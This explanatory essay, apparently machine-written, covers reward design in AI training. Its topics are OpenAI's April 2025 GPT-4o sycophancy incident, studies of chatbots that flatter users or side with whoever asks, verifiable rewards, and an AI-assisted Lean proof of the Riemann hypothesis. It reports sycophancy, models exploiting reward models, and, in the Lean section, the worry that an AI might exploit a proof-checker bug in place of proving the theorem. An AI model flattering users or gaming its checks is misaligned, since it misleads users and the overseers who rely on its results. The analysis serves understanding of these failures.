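The weights matter just as much. Suppose a rubric for the refrigerator poem gives a weight of 1 for beginning with sensory details, 1 for using a metaphor and w for originality. Poem A does the first two things but is predictable. Poem B begins with a conversation, uses a metaphor and is original. Their rewards are

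A: 2/(2 + w)  B: (1 + w)/(2 + w).

A wins by 0.8 to 0.6 if w is 0.5, but B wins by 0.75 to 0.5 if w is 2. Like Ana and Ben, who weighed accuracy and style differently, two developers could agree on every fact about both poems and still train their models to write different kinds of poetry.

A high rubric score is therefore only indirect evidence that people will like a text. Motwani and colleagues used both rubric scores from GPT-5.2 and comparisons by human readers. The comparisons are better evidence of readers' tastes because they don't depend on whether the rubric lists the right qualities.

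Weights meant to predict what readers will enjoy can be wrong. Hume held that the rules of art come from experience of what has pleased people, and said of supposed faults in a poem, "If they are found to please, they cannot be faults". A developer can likewise check whether readers prefer the poems that score highest, and change the weights if they don't. But one set of weights can't suit readers who want opposite things. The 60% who like plain prose and the 40% who like ornate prose would need two rubrics, or one rubric with a criterion that the text be in the style its reader requested.

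## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: approval at the moment and approval on reflection

Some readers prefer plain prose and others prefer ornate prose, but one person's preferences can also change over time. Someone may enjoy a flattering reply on Monday and wish on Friday that it had been franker. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that users had liked in tests, then withdrew it within days because it agreed with people and flattered them too much, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*.

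### Thumbs-up as a reward

The update changed GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such models with several reward signals. When choosing these signals, the company considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its written rules for model behavior, and whether users like them. It therefore considers correctness and user approval separately at first, but training combines the signals.

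The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI gave no measurements of what each change contributed, so the thumbs data is a likely but unproven cause.

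Some invented numbers show how a new signal can tip the balance. Suppose the main signal gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs have a weight of w, then

total reward = (1 − w) × main signal + w × thumbs.

The frank reply scores higher when w is 0.2, by 0.74 to 0.66, but the flattering reply scores higher when w is 0.4, by 0.72 to 0.68. The order changes when w passes one third, even though nobody has changed their mind about either reply. A reward model that overvalues flattery would raise the flattering reply's score further.

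A thumbs-up, like a rater's single verdict on a summary, doesn't show whether the user was judging accuracy or style. OpenAI found thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings useful because a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". But a thumbs-up is weaker evidence that nothing went wrong, since a user who is told something false and pleasant has no reason to complain.

### Five days in April

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual offline tests, which score a model on prepared sets of tasks, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new model and the company compares their ratings, choices and usage with those for the old model. These users seemed to like the update.

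OpenAI's expert testers were less sure. They talk to each new model before its release, a check that relies partly on "judgment and taste". Some said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", and some worried about its tone and style. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI chose to follow its users' approval rather than the unease of a few testers.

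OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to the company, the new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

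OpenAI later described the launch as "the wrong call". Users in the test apparently liked the model, so the launch would have been hard to fault if their approval had been the only question. But the company had used that approval as evidence that the model would be good for them, which it acknowledged when it wrote that it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly. Its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, which led to replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

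### Flu, a sonnet and a quarrel

The word "sycophancy" covers at least three different failures, which three invented exchanges can illustrate.

In one example, a user tells a chatbot that antibiotics cure flu and that her doctor was wrong to refuse them. The chatbot replies that she knows her own body best and that antibiotics should clear it up. This reply is incorrect because a virus causes flu and antibiotics don't work on viruses. It is still incorrect if she likes it and never learns of the error.

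In another case, a user shares a poem for a sonnet competition. It has 17 lines and compares love to a rose, a flame and a journey. The chatbot calls it a flawless sonnet that is sure to move the judges. This failure is partly about correctness and partly about preference. Anyone can count the lines and see that the poem breaks the usual rule of 14, and a well-read critic could show that the comparisons are clichés. But the user may know this and still love the poem without being mistaken.

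In the last, a user called Dan has quarrelled with his brother and refused to help him move house. He asks the chatbot whether that was all right. It replies that Dan doesn't owe anyone his weekend and was right to put himself first. Dan gives the reply a thumbs-up. Ten days later, having learned nothing new about the quarrel, he wishes the chatbot had asked how his brother saw it.

The chatbot told Dan nothing he could look up and find to be false, and he had no work for it to assess. If anything went wrong, it was that he approved of a reply at the time and rejected it on reflection.

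### Was Dan's thumbs-up a mistake?

If a preference judgement sets its own standard, Dan's thumbs-up can't have been wrong unless he pressed the wrong button. It accurately recorded what he felt, and his later regret doesn't change that. But if the question was whether he wants a chatbot to reply this way when he asks for advice, Dan himself would now say that his answer was wrong.

A preference judgement is therefore safe from error only when it reports what someone likes at the moment of judging. It can mislead a developer who treats it as evidence of a considered preference. Christiano's phrase about how much people expect to like the consequences of an action already refers to how they will feel later. Dan liked the reply but was a poor judge of how he would feel after following it.

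Suppose 60 of 100 users in an A/B test prefer the agreeable reply on the day. On reflection, 20 of them change their minds, and 4 of the 40 who preferred the other reply switch to the agreeable one. The agreeable reply now has 44 supporters and loses. The test result on the day would have been the same if nobody had changed their mind.

There is some evidence that such reversals happen. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for cases in which it might distort a user's beliefs, make value judgements on the user's behalf, or take over personal decisions. Among conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of this received more thumbs-up than average. But Anthropic reports that approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted on the advice or adopted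 Claude's value judgements. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, and wrote afterwards that they should have listened to their own intuition.

These are different conversations, so they don't show the same person approving of a reply and later rejecting it. People who rate conversations also may not be typical, and those whose messages went well had less reason to come back and mention it. Still, we would expect this pattern if approval at the time often fails to predict approval afterwards.

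Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them were an exception, because they kept rating their conversations favourably. Reflection can't correct such ratings until the users learn the facts. For example, a user who believes that antibiotics cure flu could still be grateful for a reply that says so, even after long reflection.

### Who may overrule the user?

One objection to considered preference is that it lets someone else overrule the user. Dan had not yet formed his later view when he pressed the button, so a developer who wanted to follow it would have had to guess. A company could then reject any rating it disliked by saying that users would think differently on reflection. It might be imposing its own view of how brothers should treat each other.

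Sharma and colleagues take this danger seriously. They distinguish values, the principles that guide a person across many situations, from shallow preferences that apply only in a particular case. But they hold that people have to discover their values for themselves, and warn that an AI can disempower users by substituting its own value judgements for theirs, even with good intentions. They also allow that the high ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer. If a person has thought about it and still wants to be told what to do, a developer who refuses can't claim to be correcting a mistake.

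The later verdict is also not always the better one. Dan might change his mind because his mother made him feel guilty, or because his brother hurt his back during the move. People tend to regret following advice that turns out badly, even when it was sensible.

The objection is strongest when a developer decides what users ought to want, and weaker when the same person makes both judgements. A developer can ask Dan again after ten days, or let him say in advance that he wants blunt advice. If he then gives a blunt reply a thumbs-down, somebody still has to decide whether to follow that rating or his earlier instruction, but both are Dan's own judgements rather than the company's.

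Users never judge most replies a second time, on reflection, so the developer has to choose a default. Agreeing with Dan is also a choice, since it affects what he does next. Asking him how his brother sees the quarrel would give him something to reflect on without telling him what to conclude.

*RLHS* (2025) describes one way to collect later judgements. The researchers simulated a marketplace and trained one model on immediate feedback and another on feedback given after a simulation had shown more about how a purchase turned out. They then had people shop with the models' help, learn more about what they had bought, and decide whether to keep or return it. The model trained on immediate feedback scored marginally higher for immediate satisfaction, which is what an ordinary thumbs-up would have measured. The method suits shopping because a product either has the feature the buyer wanted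 or doesn't, whereas how Dan will feel about his brother is harder to simulate.

### Eight rounds with an agreeable chatbot

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how agreeable replies affect people in quarrels like Dan's. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves as someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict. They then read an AI reply that either supported that person or agreed with Reddit. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Both versions of the chatbot ran on GPT-4o. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, the researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

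The table shows how people's average ratings after agreeable replies compared with those after disapproving ones.

| Rating | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

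For people discussing their own conflicts, the 25% rise is about one point on a seven-point scale, from roughly 4.2 to 5.2. People who imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person. After an agreeable reply, 50% of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% otherwise.

The study's main weakness is that it had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving replies making people feel more in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues explain that when they tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval. In the live experiment, nobody established who had been at fault in the real conflicts, so feeling less guilty may sometimes have been reasonable.

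The researchers also didn't ask participants what they thought after a week's reflection, so the ratings don't show that anyone would have rejected the agreeable replies. But they suggest a problem with relying on reflection. If a reply makes Dan more certain that he was right, he may be less likely to reconsider, and his later approval would come partly from the flattery.

Some of the approval may also have rested on a mistaken belief that the agreeable chatbot was impartial. Participants described it as "objective" and "fair" about as often as the disapproving one, although the researchers had told the agreeable one to take the user's side. If participants had known this, they might have rated its advice lower, even if they still wanted the same things from an adviser.

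Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found less cause for concern. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger or how much tax someone owed. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot. One version of the chatbot resembled ordinary ChatGPT, and the other had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning.

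The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings about 0.22 standard deviations closer together. It also made people's answers slightly more accurate on questions that had a correct answer. For the more sycophantic version, 77% of considerations supported the user's leaning, and talking to it had no clear effect on how far apart people's choices were. Conlon and Schwardmann think that even an agreeable chatbot raises enough points people had overlooked to outweigh its bias. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would drive choices further apart.

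Participants also rated the more sycophantic version slightly lower, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 points for enjoyment on five-point scales. This doesn't contradict the other study, which compared approval with outright disapproval in conflicts where people's self-respect was at stake. People may want some agreement without always wanting more, and they may want more of it about a family quarrel than about a tax bill.

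### Remedies, and models in 2026

OpenAI first promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight in its use of feedback, to steer models away from sycophancy in training and in their system prompts, and to let users choose between several default personalities. In its second post, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy before each launch and an early trial for users who want to give feedback. It also promised to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good.

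Of these remedies, letting users choose a personality leaves the decision with them, while letting staff block launches allows staff to overrule them. That makes sense if staff use this power against false claims and leave matters of taste to users, but replies like the one Dan received are not clearly one or the other. Measuring long-term satisfaction should help with Dan, who changed his mind, but not with users who keep believing something false.

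Evidence on whether sycophancy has fallen since then is mixed. Anthropic said in January 2026 that it had been declining from one generation of its models to the next but had not disappeared. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 54 other models from eight companies and found that all raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that average sycophancy scores for Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 for generation 2.0 to 1.83 for 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for 3.0.

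The clearest progress is on questions of fact. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), four recent models almost never gave in on an older set of tests, which included questions with false premises. But in a small sample of moral conflicts told from each side in turn, models still usually assured both parties that they were not in the wrong. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which 11 models sided with whichever party was asking in 48% of cases. A quarrel can be nobody's fault, but Dan can't learn whether he is at fault from a chatbot that supports whoever is asking.

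Longer conversations also expose problems that single questions miss. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) had an AI play a user who sends five messages and often keeps pressing for agreement. Another AI then judged whether the model being tested had given way without good reason, praised more than the evidence justified, or failed in some related way. Eight widely used models each failed between 26.2% and 64.4% of the 390 scenarios, with OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra at 27.4%. Nearly all the failures came after the first reply. *FIGS* favoured scenarios that one model had already failed, so the rates for ordinary conversations are probably lower. It did not test GPT-4o, so its results can't show how far models have improved since 2025.

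An instruction to put accuracy first cut GPT-6-Astra's failure rate to 3.1%, but it also made models colder. In 110 other scenarios, Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether models acknowledged what users had said about their feelings, described it accurately and left decisions to the users. With the instruction, GPT-6-Astra's failure rate on these scenarios rose from 0.9% to 15.5%, and that of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. The colder replies mostly ignored or misdescribed what users felt. Models very rarely overrode a user's choices, with or without the instruction. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth prevented most of these added failures in the four models they tried it on, although they had tuned the prompt to their own scoring rules.

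## The Riemann hypothesis proof: certified correctness and the value of a result

A computer can settle whether a mathematical proof is valid by checking every step, but no calculation can show whether Dan should have helped his brother move. In November 2026, computers verified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. Some of the mathematicians who welcomed the result still felt that something was missing.

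### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns the *zeta function*. For a number s greater than 1, its value is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured that every other zero has a real part of 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how far the prime numbers stray from their expected distribution, so the hypothesis limits how irregular the primes can be.

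On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the Riemann zeta function. He published it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Someone reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it.

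The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both versions passed all of his checks, including one that covered 1,484,729 definitions and theorems in the longer version.

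### What a proof checker checks

A formal proof includes every step, down to the axioms and basic rules of logic, even the steps that an ordinary proof leaves for its readers to fill in. Writing one by hand used to take years. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took roughly 20 work-years. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

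A small part of Lean called the *kernel* checks the proof. Given that every multiple of 4 is even and that 12 is a multiple of 4, it accepts the conclusion that 12 is even. If the next step concludes that 12 is a multiple of 8, the kernel rejects the proof. Crowdworkers missed errors when the tone was assertive, but tone doesn't affect the kernel's check.

Like Hart's official scorer, the kernel applies a rule and can apply it wrongly. Lean had such a bug in 2026 that could have let a false proof through. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models had become very good at finding these bugs, and that some people worried an AI might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. He had not seen an AI try this without being asked to.

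Lean's users therefore ran several checkers that different programmers had written in different languages. A bug in one is unlikely to be in all the others, whereas raters often miss the same errors. Two of the checkers, including one by Breitner, also come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, as long as set theory is consistent.

### Proving the right statement

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement written in the file, but people still have to check that this statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis.

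Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates the problem with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone could write this in Lean for all natural numbers, forgetting that Lean counts 0 as one. The statement would then be false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement as well formed but reject any attempted proof.

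Anyone who tried to prove the statement would soon notice that mistake. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If a file defined the zeta function as equal to 1 everywhere, the function would have no zeros, and a proof that all its zeros lie in the right place would take a line or two. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, because each step follows.

Alpöge could not have chosen a convenient wording of the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. A contributor had added it years earlier "just for fun", according to the note on that change, *feat (number_theory/zeta_function): relate to Dirichlet series*. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added the theory of these functions to the library.

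Mathlib's statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. Riemann's conjecture needs no exception for 1 because the zeta function has no value there. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one at 1 and the statement excludes that point. A reader has to know this to see that the exception is harmless. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

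People judge whether a formal statement matches the conjecture by reading it, but this is still a judgement about correctness. The experts could all have missed a faulty definition, and someone could have shown them the error. Their agreement is good evidence because they know the subject and looked for mistakes.

Other results need more of this reading. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. According to Xena, about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who assumed "checked in Lean" covered the main theorem would have been wrong for about 13% of the 290 results.

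The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement alone depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to Xena, nobody was known to claim they had checked all the important ones, and the strongest evidence for the statement was that Axiom's system had proved it. The proof is evidence against some mistakes, such as a definition that left out a real group, because the theorem is a complete list and the omission would make it false and impossible to prove. But the proof doesn't rule out a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove.

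### Correct but not yet understood

Alpöge admitted that he was presenting "a complete argument before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". He could have generated a huge written version, but thought it inappropriate to publish something unreadable, so he released only the Lean code. He expected others to simplify the argument quickly and said he would do his best to understand and explain it.

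By 22 November, Rubinstein had written, with help from three AI systems, a 265-page draft guide for human readers. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements, none of which it proves outright. A reader who followed every page would learn why those statements imply the hypothesis, but would have to rely on Lean for proof of the statements themselves.

The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean* reports that he also distinguished establishing that a theorem is true from explaining why it is true.

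For some purposes, it is enough to know that a theorem is true. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, which is certain to be right if the generalized hypothesis is true. In a later version of the test, which relies on the same condition, a number n must be prime if it passes a quick check for every base up to 2(ln n)². For a 100-digit number, that means about 106,000 checks. The new proof removes the condition, so a programmer can rely on the test without reading the proof. The practical gain is small, because mathematicians have since found tests that need no unproved assumption, but many other theorems also assume the hypothesis.

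### Solved problems as a proxy

Mathematicians were arguing about the value of AI proofs before this one appeared. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by himself and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. It came out on 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced a solution to another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

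The medallists accepted that AI could now solve major problems but objected to AI companies using them as a benchmark, because solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists complained that companies rush out solutions without isolating the new methods or citing earlier work, and warned that mass-producing "true/false" statements could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

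The number of solved problems can fail as a proxy for how much mathematicians have learned. Suppose they can absorb the ideas of ten major proofs a year. While they solve ten problems a year themselves, the count is a good measure of their learning. If AI solves a hundred, the count rises tenfold, but mathematicians still absorb ten. They may absorb fewer if students stop working on the problems that would have trained them.

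Others had already said that theorems are not the real product. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) had called them the "residue" of mathematical work a month earlier, and Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy* quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston to the same effect.

Some replies questioned the goal. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, to those who want understanding and value problems as a means to it. Gowers, a Fields medallist, did not want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians that their temperament was wrong.

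In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that understanding is "not canonical but relative", and that mathematicians already build on theorems they haven't fully digested. M. Levent Doğan agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but points out that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for producing papers. On his account, mathematicians adopted a similar proxy for understanding well before AI companies did.

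Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* compares the medallists' fears to earlier worries about ballpoint pens and calculators, which mostly proved unfounded. The comparison is weak evidence about AI, because a calculator doesn't take over the research problem its user is working on. But the declaration doesn't measure the harm either, so its warning is a forecast.

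### Can a mathematician be wrong about understanding?

Whether someone understands a proof is largely a question of fact. A mathematician may feel that she has followed an argument, then find that she can't say where it uses an assumption, spot a broken step, or apply the method to a new problem. She was wrong about her own understanding, though she could hardly be wrong in this way about which poem she enjoys.

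Nguyen is right that understanding is relative, since a proof may explain the hypothesis to a specialist and baffle a graduate student. But this doesn't make understanding a matter of preference, because whether a reader understands a proof doesn't depend on whether they like it.

How much to value understanding is a matter of preference. Two mathematicians could agree that the proof is correct and that nobody fully understands it, but disagree about whether to celebrate. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the medallists, compared AI solutions to airdropping someone on the summit of Everest, which is very different from climbing it. The comparison will persuade people who value the climb, but someone who only needs the result, like a scientist who needs a weather station on the summit, would be happy with the airdrop.

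These preferences may also change on reflection. Someone who has wondered for years whether the hypothesis is true might realize, once Lean has verified a proof, that they mostly wanted to know why it is true.

The medallists' declaration combines a factual claim with a preference. Whether a flood of AI solutions will leave mathematicians understanding less is a factual question, which could be investigated by testing what students and researchers learn. Making understanding the primary goal is a preference, and Gowers could reject it while sharing their worries about the flood.

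### Training on answers a program can check

After the Riemann proof, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said he expected its methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the comment in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes in detail how a developer can train a model on verifiable rewards. The company first trained a model called R1-Zero on mathematics and coding problems, checking its work against known answers or sets of tests. The model wrote several answers to each problem, and the training procedure compared each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

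advantage = (reward − average reward)/standard deviation of the rewards.

If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a group of 16 answers with 4 right has an average reward of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58, so training makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. On a 2024 competition for American school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training.

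DeepSeek avoided reward models at this stage because a system in heavy training can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often mixed languages. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, based on the share of words in that language. The reward made R1 slightly less accurate, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred reasoning they could read.

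For general requests, such as writing and conversation, DeepSeek had no rule that could identify the right answer, so it used reward models trained on preferences. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in R1's final stage, again to prevent the model from exploiting them.

A mechanical check can also miss errors. A check that compares only final answers accepts a lucky guess or a flawed argument that ends in the right number. Wen and colleagues used two simple mechanical tests as a reward, and some programs passed them but failed the full set. Lean's kernel is much stricter because it checks every step.

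### The score in Go and the funny joke

AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's post *RLHF is just barely RL* (2024) compares a real objective with what a reward model measures. AlphaGo, DeepMind's system for the board game Go, learned from whether it won. Karpathy imagined training it with RLHF instead, by asking people which of two board positions they preferred. He called the resulting reward model a "vibe check" that would reward positions that looked good to people. The system would then find odd positions that scored highly but didn't lead to wins.

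In Go, a person who prefers the losing position has made a mistake, and the end of the game will show it. But Karpathy gives telling a joke as an example of a task with no obvious objective reward. If the raters are the audience for the joke, their amusement is close to the objective.

Lean's check of the proof can be a real objective or a proxy, depending on what we want to know. It settles whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, just as the final score settles who won a game of Go. But it is indirect evidence of whether mathematicians have learned anything, and running more proof checkers would not make that evidence more direct.

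The same ambiguity affects Wei's five conditions for a task to be easy to verify: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result closely tracks quality, and solutions are easy to rank by quality. The Riemann proof does poorly on two of these even if we judge only whether it is correct. One of Rubinstein's checks of the short version took five hours, and a checker only accepts or rejects a proof, so it can't rank two valid ones.

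Whether the proof meets the other conditions depends on what "good" means. If a good proof only has to be valid, mathematicians agree on what they want, and Lean can check for it almost perfectly. They agree much less when a good proof also has to explain, and Lean can then check only part of what they want. Wei's claim that AI is easier to train on verifiable tasks is therefore a reason to expect faster progress on validity than on explanation.

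### The compact edition and the readable one

The reading experiment used a measure of what users liked in place of a check of what was true. The Riemann proof illustrates the opposite mistake, treating what can be checked as all that is wanted. If a developer gives a model a reward of 1 for every proof that Lean accepts, a 17-million-line proof earns the same reward as a 20-page argument that a student could follow. The training doesn't favour clarity, even if the developer cares a great deal about it.

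An obvious remedy is to subtract a small amount for each line:

reward = 1 − (number of lines)/100,000,000.

Alpöge's original proof would then score 0.83 and the 76,000-line version about 0.999. Sernau and his colleagues call the 76,000-line version the compact edition. But they also released a readable edition of about 300,000 lines, which would score 0.997. A program can count lines easily, but the shortest proof is not always the easiest to read.

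Large libraries of formal mathematics raise the same problem. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, some of them leading Lean experts, support large-scale formalization but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. The kernel can't prevent that, because a clumsy definition can be consistent and still make later proofs harder to write.

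To reward explanation, a developer would have to involve readers. Mathematicians could study a proof, then look for an error planted in it or use its method on a new problem. These tests have right answers, so they could measure how much the readers had understood. But they couldn't determine how many new theorems it is worth giving up for a proof that people understand, because that depends on what people want from mathematics.
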